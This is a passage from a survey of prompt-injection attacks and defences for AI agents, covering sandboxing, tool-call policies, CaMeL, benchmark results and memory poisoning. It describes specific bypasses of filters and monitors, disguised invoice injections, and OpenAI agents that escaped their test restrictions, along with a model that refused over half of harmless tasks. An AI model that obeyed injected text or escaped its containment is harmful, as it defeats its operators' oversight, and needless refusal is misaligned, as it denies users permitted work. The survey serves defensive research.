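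Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent reading outside text to a web page that loads program code from other sites. The risk to the web page is tolerable because browsers track which address each script came from. The page's owner can list the permitted sources, and the browser can confine outside content to a restricted frame. Agents lack both protections because the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and a model has no dependable way to give one sentence in its input less authority than another.

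David C concluded in December 2025 that developers should stop treating prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection, the attack on databases that parameterised queries prevent. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged person tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that anyone can fully repair a model. He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

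A developer can add partial defences, such as marking outside text, without restructuring a finished agent. The same is true of filters that block known phrases, but David C warns against them because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Pirch and colleagues suggest going further and giving each tool call a fresh context that holds only the data it needs, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory. None of the four agents they examined did this. The tools in those agents pass results to one another through a shared list of messages, so separating the tools would mean rebuilding the main loop.

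Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, propose a less drastic change in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. The model first writes out the instructions it intends to follow. Ordinary code then traces each one to its source and can refuse any that came from outside, or ask the user about it. This works only if the model lists the instructions faithfully. The researchers think it would be easier to train a model to do that than to resist every attack, though they haven't shown it. They also ask whether an agent that spots a hidden instruction should keep using the rest of the document. With a supplier's invoice it probably shouldn't, because whoever hid the instruction may also have changed the account number.

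### Won't better models be enough?

Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. The success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses. This may be good enough for an agent that only sorts newsletters, but even at the 0.1% rate, an agent that can make payments would be fooled by about one in every thousand hostile emails.

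A model can also fail without confusing instructions with data. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. One of the prompt's routine-looking steps was to send the employee's credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. A more suspicious model might have stopped to ask, but Anthropic says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". Only limits on file access and network traffic would have blocked the transfer whatever the model decided.

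A robust model still helps, because it makes fewer forbidden requests that the outer defences have to catch. But the case for an outside monitor depends on how much harm one failure could do, and that harm grows as people give their agents more access.

### Permissions that change with each task

Android can limit apps because most apps have a fixed purpose. The developer of a weather app declares the permissions it needs, and the user accepts or refuses them. An agent may book a flight in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon, so no developer can list in advance exactly which permissions it will need.

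Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By then the agent's context contains text from the page, some of it possibly hostile, and that text could influence any model that uses the context to determine the new permissions. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

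A fixed rule can be both too strict and too loose. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent send money only to a recipient named by the user. If the user writes "please pay the bill from this address", the rule blocks a legitimate payment because the recipient's details are in the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online, where a malicious page can inflate the amount. The payment still goes through because the rule restricts only the recipient.

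Even for a single task, some of the permissions an agent needs can't be known at the start. An agent investigating a crash may discover halfway through that it needs a log file, and it can't tell which other files matter until it has read the log. Tests of defences seldom include such work. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular benchmark, require the agent to change its plan or permissions. A defence that freezes the plan at the start can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still get in the way of office work.

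Broad limits are easy to add to a finished agent. A vendor doesn't need to know the agent's next task to stop it from writing outside one folder or contacting unlisted websites. Permissions fitted to each task are harder to add because they require a component that derives them from the user's request and revises them as work proceeds. An agent built around a single loop has no such component.

Researchers disagree about whether a second model should monitor an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that a model is an unpredictable monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues add that if a monitor is right 99% of the time, attackers will look for the other 1%. The preferred alternative is to translate the user's request into a formal policy, which ordinary code then enforces. But someone has to check that the policy matches the request, and the paper concedes that any automatic check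 would also be probabilistic.

Xiang and colleagues accept a model in this role because some decisions depend on meaning. Suppose a billing service retires a web address and the agent proposes a new one. A simple rule can't distinguish a routine replacement from an unrelated, risky source of data. The researchers would let a model judge the change, but show it only a structured record of the proposal, never the raw web page. That seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary work. For large payments, a fixed limit or a telephone call is still safer.

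### Rules about meaning, checks on commands

People state rules in terms such as "don't share customer data", but an agent acts through clicks, keystrokes and commands, which carry no label identifying customer data. Conventional computers have several layers between a person's purpose and the hardware, and each layer has the information it needs for its decisions. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser may change, and the browser decides which cookies to send to which website. An agent often turns a sentence directly into a command, with no layer in between that could apply a rule about customer data.

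A data leak in Claude Code shows what can happen when developers try to decide what is safe one command at a time. When Anthropic launched the product, Claude could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change files, run commands or use the network. To reduce interruptions, the harness let Claude run commands listed as harmless without asking. One of these commands could also send information to an outside server, so hidden text in a code file could get Claude to read a secret and send it out without the user's approval.

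The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands", which Anthropic corrected in version 1.0.4. *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), in the public database OSV, rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.1 out of 10. Whoever approved the command presumably considered its normal uses, but an attacker looks for anything else it can do and needs only one wrong judgement on a long list.

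Anthropic's documentation, as of October 2026, warns that rules in such lists that try to constrain a command's details "are fragile", because the model can write the same command in many ways. Lecture slides from UT Austin add that rules on tool calls don't govern the programs those calls start. For restrictions that must hold, Anthropic points users to the sandbox, which the operating system enforces however the model writes the command.

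Anthropic added that sandbox in October 2025, after problems with the approval prompts. Users approved about 93% of them, and within weeks of launch were paying less attention to them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox restricts both files and network connections because either restriction alone would fail. An agent with free network access could send out any secret it read, while one with free access to files could alter them to escape the sandbox and then reach the network. The retrofit succeeded, and it also made the product more convenient by reducing prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic could add the sandbox without altering the model because macOS and Linux already had ways to restrict files and network access.

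A sandbox that checks only where data is going can still let an attacker steal it through an approved destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, must contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude send a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving a destination means approving every function available there. They added a proxy that also checks which session a request belongs to.

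Browser agents have a similar problem, since a click at a certain point on the screen might post a comment or delete an account, and the click alone doesn't show which. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that instead checks the web request the click produces, which does show the difference. It relies on website developers to explain what their requests mean. A vendor can also replace the command line with narrow tools such as "create payment draft", which give a monitor a specific action to check. But this requires redesigning the agent, which can then no longer improvise with a short script.

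### Labels that end up on everything

Information flow control could, in principle, solve part of the payment problem. The harness would label the supplier's email as external and the accounts record as confidential. One rule would keep confidential data from leaving the firm, and another would keep external text from determining where money goes.

The difficulty begins when the model combines them. In an ordinary program, software can follow a value from one variable to the next. Nobody can yet trace reliably which parts of a model's input influenced which parts of its output, so a cautious harness has to assume that all of them did. If a model produces output y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, and L stands for a set of labels, then

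L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

A two-line reply to the supplier, "Thank you, we will pay on Friday", would carry the labels "outside" and "confidential". The harness would block it, even though it reveals almost nothing. The reply then joins the message list, and everything the model writes afterwards inherits its labels. Researchers call this label explosion. Once every item carries every label, the rules block nearly all work, or somebody switches them off.

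In established systems, an authorised person or rule can make controlled exceptions, such as releasing a particular piece of confidential data or trusting a particular piece of outside data for one purpose. Each exception needs a sound reason, but a user who is asked to approve every one gets tired and clicks "yes" without checking. A digital signature can help by proving who wrote a document, but the author can still be wrong or malicious.

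A vendor can add coarse labels to an existing agent quite easily, because the harness already records which tool supplied each message and which website a page came from. But it can't separate the sources that are mixed together in a reply. One remedy is to keep sources in separate contexts so that their labels never merge, as in the payment design, where the model that reads email has no payment tool. Researchers are also exploring ways to measure influence, for instance by removing one input and seeing how much the model's choice of action changes, but vendors can't install this yet.

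Persistent memory makes adding protection late a bigger problem for agents than for other software. If a vendor only starts labeling notes as trusted or untrusted in an agent's second year, the notes from the first year remain unlabeled. The vendor must then either distrust all the old notes or trust all of them, including any that an attacker planted.

### Three earlier retrofits

Computer engineers have added basic protections to widely used systems before, with mixed results.

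Computers hold programs and data in the same memory. For decades attackers exploited this by supplying data that overflowed its allotted space and getting the processor to run it as code. Non-executable memory prevents this last step: the operating system marks each region as either writable or executable, and the processor refuses to run anything in a writable one. Microsoft added this protection to Windows XP in 2004. It stopped the simplest attacks, but attackers learned to build new ones from fragments of the victim program's own code, a technique Hovav Shacham described in a 2007 paper.

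*SoK*, a 2013 survey of such defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, found that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. Stronger protections existed, but few vendors would accept a slowdown of more than about 10% or a loss of compatibility with older programs. A 2026 survey by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, also called *SoK*, describes a continuing cycle of defence and bypass, and attributes it partly to defences that fail once the assumptions behind them change.

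Parameterised queries did better, and David C reports that SQL injection is now rare on websites. Programmers had to fix vulnerable queries, but they could rewrite them one at a time, and each rewritten query was safe from then on.

Browsers needed two rounds of redesign. In the late 2000s, their makers moved web pages into separate, sandboxed processes, which kept hostile pages away from the user's files, but pages from different sites could still share a process. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain why sharing a process became untenable after researchers disclosed Spectre, a hardware flaw that allows code to read other data in its own process. Google responded by giving each site its own process, a change it turned on for desktop users in 2018.

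Mozilla began similar work on Firefox in April 2018 and was still rolling it out in May 2021. The Hacker News (2021) called the earlier patches a "band-aid". Separate processes also use more memory. Computerworld reported that on Android, Google at first isolated only sites where users log in with a password, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes a Chrome engineer on the bypasses his team later had to close in one browser feature after another.

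### What made them work, and whether agents qualify

All three protections enforced a distinction that already existed. Most programs kept code apart from data, database languages distinguished commands from values, and every web page had an address. Each protection was also hard to bypass because it sat in the processor, the database engine or the operating system. Legitimate software rarely needed to violate these distinctions, so most of it kept working. Distribution also mattered, because a few companies could send new browsers to nearly everyone, while programmers had to update millions of database queries in their own software. This probably helps explain why the database change took a decade.

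Protection can be added to a finished agent where it touches the rest of the computer, because files, network connections and credentials have clear boundaries that existing software can guard. NemoClaw, which Nvidia released in March 2026, does this by running an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. As Pirch and colleagues describe it, the wrapper limits which files the agent can change, keeps credentials out of its reach and filters its network traffic. But it doesn't change what happens inside the agent, where tools still share one context and a malicious skill can still replace a trusted tool with its own version.

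Protection is hard to add inside the model because there is no existing boundary between instructions and data to enforce, and legitimate tasks would constantly need to cross one. Pirch and colleagues accordingly find no robust equivalent of non-executable memory for language models. Browsers are a more hopeful precedent because their makers assumed that some pages would be hostile and limited what those pages could reach. Even so, browser makers took about ten years to get from the first sandbox to one process per site.

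### Could a capable model defeat the checks?

If vendors rely on outside controls, a capable enough model may find a way around them. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents in internal testing escaped their restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that those restrictions had gaps which its principles rule out, so the incident shows a faulty implementation and doesn't prove that containment must fail. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a defender of containment can explain almost any escape that way afterwards. The paper also acknowledges that containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

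Its better argument is that controls outside the model are easier to improve. Engineers can read an explicit policy, compare it with a specification and trace why the monitor refused an action. If they narrow the set of permitted actions and the monitor works correctly, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, which retraining a model does not guarantee. A small monitor also becomes more valuable as the model becomes more capable, because the model has less code in which to find a mistake.

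A vendor that secures a finished agent can borrow proven components, but it has to write new code to connect them to a product that nobody designed around them. Anthropic's experience suggests that mistakes are likely to be in that new code. The virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes in its products, which engineers elsewhere had hardened over many years, proved dependable, but a proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed in Claude Cowork.

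## Experiments on adding defences to existing agents

A vendor with a finished agent can choose among many published defences, which differ in how much of the agent they change. A filter only screens what the model reads. Further training alters the model, a policy on tool calls puts a check between the model and its tools, and a system such as CaMeL replaces the agent's main loop. Researchers have tested all of these on experimental agents, and persistent attackers beat most of the ones that are easy to install.

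### How the tests work

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office jobs. The paper *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and the version in use in 2026 has 949 cases. Each case pairs a user's ordinary task, such as paying a bill stored in a file, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a different account. The attacker's text appears where outside text naturally would, such as in the body of an email (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent sent the money or, in other cases, a message. Researchers then report the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the agent completed.

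AgentDojo comes with a fixed attack text, in which someone posing as Emma Johnson asks the agent to do another task before its real one. A defence can learn to spot this text and still miss every other attack, so researchers also use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested.

### Filters, markings and reminders

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked and revised the best ones. Against agents, a language model wrote the proposals and had up to 800 tries per case. It received the agent's output and, where there was a filter, the filter's confidence score.

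Several of the twelve defences require little change to the agent. Spotlighting marks outside text to show the model where it came from. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. MELON runs the agent again, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON classifies them as caused by the outside text.

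The table gives the results for two models. The attack figures come from 80 AgentDojo cases and the completion figures from all 97 tasks. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
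| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

Fixed attacks are a poor guide to security. GPT-5 Mini withstood all of them but failed in three cases out of four once the attacks were adaptive. PIGuard and Spotlighting cut successful attacks on that model by about a third. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

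MELON depends on the attacker not knowing how it works. When the attack model was given the design, it wrote instructions that the agent was told to ignore if it was only summarising a file. This raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3.3 from 76% to 95%. Data Sentinel, another of the twelve defences, prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. The attackers got past it by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it. RPO targets jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Attacks on it succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases.

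The team also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios where people could be compared with the automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. These results show that attacks exist, but not that an average attacker would find them. In some challenges against GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% of submissions worked, even though contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

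A real attacker usually knows much less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who can see only which attempts succeed, as a fraudster can by watching a bank account. An attack model revised its text over six rounds, which raised the success rate of attacks against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

One of those attacks closely resembles the supplier's invoice. The fixed version put a message to the AI assistant inside a bill, and PIGuard removed nearly all of it. The revised version was only a bill, with a small "account verification fee", the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard let the whole text through, and the agent paid. A stricter filter that flagged all payment details would also block genuine bills.

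### Training the model to resist

Further training can add a defence without changing the rest of the agent, but only someone who can retrain the model can use it. Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ and Meta SecAlign, which use examples of injected instructions to train a model to ignore them. Their attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Meta SecAlign was 2%, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, also failed every time.

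The researchers compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a set of weak attacks didn't protect models from new ones. Training helped only when developers generated fresh attacks throughout the process, and only against the kinds of attack they had used.

Yet newer models resist attacks far better than older ones. With no added defence, Ma and colleagues' attack succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as evidence of general robustness, and cite a large public competition in 2026 in which every frontier model tested failed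 at least some of the time. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.7 support that caution, because they got much worse once an attacker could adapt and retry.

Fable 5 was so cautious that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, even with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with prompt injection, so it might refuse fewer tasks in a real office. By contrast, in Nasr and colleagues' tests, Meta SecAlign completed 73% of tasks, compared with 57% for the Llama model it was built from.

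### Policies on tool calls

A policy on tool calls lets the model read hostile text but limits what it can do afterwards. Ma and colleagues tested three systems of this kind. Progent permits only tool calls that fit the user's request and updates its policy as the agent works. DRIFT also derives a permitted course of action from the request, and adds a model that looks for instructions that conflict with it. ROPE traces where sensitive values came from, so that an account number, for example, must come from the user.

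On the banking tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 67% of the adaptive attacks succeeded with no defence and none succeeded against ROPE. With ROPE, the agent completed 50% of the 16 harmless tasks, down from 56%, a difference of one task. Across all three sets of tasks, Progent cut the attack success rate on the same model from 52.4% to 7.7%, and task completion fell by less than four points. DRIFT cut the attack success rate to 6.4%, but task completion fell by about 18 points. Attackers can also try to fool DRIFT's judging model, and Ma and colleagues generally had more success attacking defences with a learned component.

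How often attacks succeed can depend on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to a given one, with requests that leave details to outside text ("pay the bill in this file") and requests that leave the action itself open ("do the tasks on my to-do list"). With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17% of the fully specified tasks and 54% of those that left the action open. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of tasks for every kind of request.

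Part of that protection comes from restricting what the agent can do. For many requests that don't specify the action, Progent and DRIFT allow only read-only tools, so an injected payment fails, but so would a genuine payment on the user's list. There were only 24 attack cases of this kind, too few to estimate a precise rate.

These comparisons leave out controls on network access. AgentDojo's bank and mailbox are simulated, so it can't measure how well a sandbox stops a real agent from sending a file to a website that isn't on the approved list.

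### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, which gives planning and reading to separate models. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a named supplier:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that finds the email, extracts the invoice number and amount, looks up the supplier's account and drafts the payment. It hasn't seen the email and never will.
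2. An interpreter runs the program. When the mail tool returns the email, the interpreter stores the text in a variable without showing it to the planner.
3. When the program needs something from the text, it calls a quarantined model. This model reads the email and returns the amount, but it has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on. Before every tool call, it checks the values against a policy, which might say that a payee's account may come only from the firm's own records.

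The hidden line about new bank details can't add a step to a program that already exists, but it can still corrupt a value, for instance by causing the quarantined model to return the wrong amount. Planning in advance protects the choice of actions, so the policy has to protect the data those actions use.

In Ma and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL allowed the fewest successful attacks, at most 1.8% on any of the five models. It also reduced task completion the most on four of them. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, completion fell from 67% to 26%.

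Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested why CaMeL lowers task completion by running it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without the policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without them and 18 with them. The policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but only five of 622 attacks succeeded without them.

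On those figures, the policies' benefits look small relative to their drawbacks, partly because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a sensible plan would never contain, so the plan alone should defeat the attack. The policies matter in the other 47, where the plan already contains an action that the attacker can misuse, such as a payment. An office that uses an agent mainly for payments would face many more such cases.

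Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays unmarked, and an email that depends on it can reveal that the account holder is rich. The system also retries failed programs from outside the interpreter, and an attacker could use a series of blocked and permitted attempts to learn a secret one bit at a time.

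*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies CaMeL's trust in the user's initial prompt as another gap. An employee who pastes in a stranger's instructions, as one did in Anthropic's internal exercise, would pass them directly to the planner.

### CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, on a small programming language, and used a computer-checked proof to show that the language tracks information correctly. Randori first tries out its program in an artificial copy of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. Its planner can also approve a specific use of outside data before it has read any. Using GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its policies on, twice as many as CaMeL. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

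In both successful attacks, the user told the agent to make the payment described in a file after the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user had authorised. If a firm tells its agent to pay an invoice as written, tracking the data can show that the account number came from the invoice but not that the number is wrong.

Dividing work among several agents creates a different weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to three agents and asked them to send a co-worker a Slack message summarising job applicants. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the one that coordinated the work both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

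The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Fixed attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. The researchers ran both systems without data policies, so neither protected against a corrupted amount or account number.

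These restrictions reduce task completion less for stronger models. GPT-4.1 completed 78% of harmless tasks with no defence and 25% under multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 fell from 87% to 66%. Among the 45 tasks that Fable 5 didn't refuse, completion fell only from 91% to 84%. Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a tool's output showed that the task needed a step the program didn't include. Better planners can foresee more of these cases, but some depend on facts that nobody could know in advance.

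Two other systems check model-written programs with the type system of an established programming language. TypeGuard blocked all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, but its policies reduced completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials. Garby and colleagues attribute that failure to AgentDojo's scoring, which can count an attack as successful when the agent just quotes a hotel review. Some of CaMeL's few failures in Ma and colleagues' tests may have the same cause, since they all came from the travel tasks.

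*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. The planner has to write long programs that anticipate what might appear on the screen, and it uses most of the extra tokens unless the system adds redundant checks.

### Giving an agent less to do

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. It recommends building narrower agents, using patterns that share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. For example, an agent that reads invoices could fill in a form for the accounts department but not submit a payment. This is design advice, and how much usefulness is lost by following it depends on which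 jobs the agent gives up.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a checklist, using an email assistant as its example. As reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule is that an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three for a job should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

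The invoice agent needs all three, so a person would have to approve its work. Approval takes time, and people quickly stopped reading the approval prompts in Claude Code. The rule also applies only within one session, so an agent with persistent memory can save a note from a hostile email and use it in a later session with access to the bank. The rule covers this only if the harness treats old notes as untrusted input.

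### The costs side by side

The percentages below are averages over the five models in Ma and colleagues' main comparison, which covers 57 tasks in banking, Slack and travel. The reminder defence repeats the user's request, much like prompt sandwiching, and DataFilter uses a model to remove injected instructions from text.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Added computation | Added approvals | Change to the agent |
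|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 23% | None | None | None |
| Reminder | 74% | 16% | A longer prompt | None | Edit the prompt |
| Spotlighting | 68% | 21% | Marked or encoded text | None | Edit how text enters the prompt |
| PromptGuard | 74% | 20% | A small classifier | None | Screen tool results |
| DataFilter | 71% | 16% | A filtering model | None | Screen tool results |
| Protect AI | 46% | 7% | A small classifier | None | Screen tool results |
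| PIGuard | 44% | 10% | A small classifier | None | Screen tool results |
| Progent | 67% | 4% | Writing and updating a policy | Possible when a rule blocks work | Check every tool call |
| DRIFT | 54% | 4% | Planning and a judging model | Possible when a rule blocks work | Check calls and screen text |
| CaMeL | 37% | 1% | About 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output | Possible when a rule blocks work | Replace the main loop |

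Both columns of percentages can be compared from row to row, because every defence faced the same tasks, models and attack method. Small differences mean little, since Ma and colleagues ran each test once and a single task changes a percentage by nearly two points. A better-equipped attacker would also succeed more often than these attack rates suggest. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers many more attempts and much more information, so their figures aren't comparable with these. The averages also hide large differences between models, and a vendor using a strong model should expect CaMeL to reduce task completion by less than this table suggests.

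CaMeL's token figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which measured the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. The other entries for computation, approvals and engineering describe the designs and were not measured for this comparison. A defence could even reduce the number of approvals if a reliable policy lets the agent do safe work without asking, as happened when Anthropic added its sandbox to Claude Code.

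Of these defences, Progent offers the best compromise for an existing agent. It stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded without it and lowered task completion by about six points, and a vendor can put it between the model and the tools. PIGuard and Protect AI stopped fewer attacks and prevented far more useful work.

### What an operator can add without a redesign

A company that runs somebody else's agent can't rewrite its main loop, but often controls the databases, credentials and network around it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance for such companies from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), published in September 2026.

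Its most important recommendation is to refuse an agent's tool calls by default. A policy engine checks each call and blocks any that no rule permits. Two existing programs, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, can do this. High-impact actions are sent to a person for review, regardless of the model's confidence.

The guidance also limits each database query to what the user may see. If an accounts clerk can't open the payroll records in the ordinary application, the agent working for that clerk can't retrieve them either. The records never reach the model, so an injected instruction can't expose them. An injected instruction could still misuse the clerk's permission to pay suppliers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

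If an agent misbehaves, the SANS and AWS guidance calls for four kinds of containment at once:

- revoke its credentials and suspend its sessions;
- block its outgoing network traffic;
- disable its tools and preserve its current state;
- restrict its access to data and record more of what it does.

An automatic circuit breaker starts this process when the agent crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. But the guidance also tells companies to collect at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning their detection rules, and their riskiest agents keep running during that month.

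An operator can also move credentials out of the agent's reach, as Anthropic did for its hosted agents. But the security company Sophos warns in SC Media that if the agent can still choose the web address, an attacker can direct the request, with the credentials attached, to a hostile server. Sophos recommends "sealed" tools that fix the address and the form of the request, though it found no single project that fully provided them.

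Only part of this advice has experimental support. The results for Progent and ROPE are evidence that checks on tool calls can work. But those systems fit their rules to each request, while a company's gateway may apply the same rules to every request. The containment steps follow long-standing security practice, but the experiments here didn't test them on agents.

### Why products haven't adopted CaMeL

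The Sophos article, written after April 2026, reports that no mainstream harness, including Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern. It also reports finding no version of CaMeL ready for production. Sophos sells security products and recommends controls that customers can install now, but the July 2026 findings of Barbaste and colleagues are consistent with its account. Neither source rules out adoption in the last months of 2026.

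The test results suggest why vendors might hesitate to add these defences. A design that loses a fifth of the tasks on a strong model, and far more on a cheap one, is hard to sell to customers who can't see the added security. Real work may also be less predictable than the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) adds more open-ended tasks to this kind of testing, but acknowledges that these don't capture the full variety of real environments.

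Benchmarks also don't measure the work of converting a product that people already use. The researchers built or configured their test agents for the experiment, with no old memories, customer settings or third-party skills to preserve. Peters-Gill and colleagues give a small indication of that work. They first had to add an exact description of each tool's output, because CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the output before seeing any. They call this a modest, one-time job for a known set of tools. A vendor whose agent uses connectors written by other people would need a description from each connector's author, and a new one whenever the output changed.

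## Experiments on planting false memories in agents

AgentDojo gives its agents no persistent memory, so an attack there has to work within one session. In an agent that keeps memories, a false one, such as a note that a supplier now uses a different bank account, puts every later invoice from that supplier at risk, even after someone deletes the email that planted it.

The saved note also loses its connection to the email. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found no robust mechanism in current agents for tracking where a stored entry came from. When the agent retrieves the note later, the text looks like something it already knows. Harnesses often place memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that models learn to trust most. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defence that inspects only tool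 results won't check a note placed there. Training a model to prioritise its system prompt may make the note more persuasive.

### What the attacker needs

Early experiments assumed a powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison* (2024), the attacker writes entries directly into an agent's memory or knowledge base. A search program finds a trigger phrase that moves any query containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector store, where the planted entries are the closest matches. The attack worked on three kinds of agent and outperformed four alternatives. But anyone who can write to the store has already broken in, so the experiment shows what a poisoned store can do, but not how easy it is to poison one.

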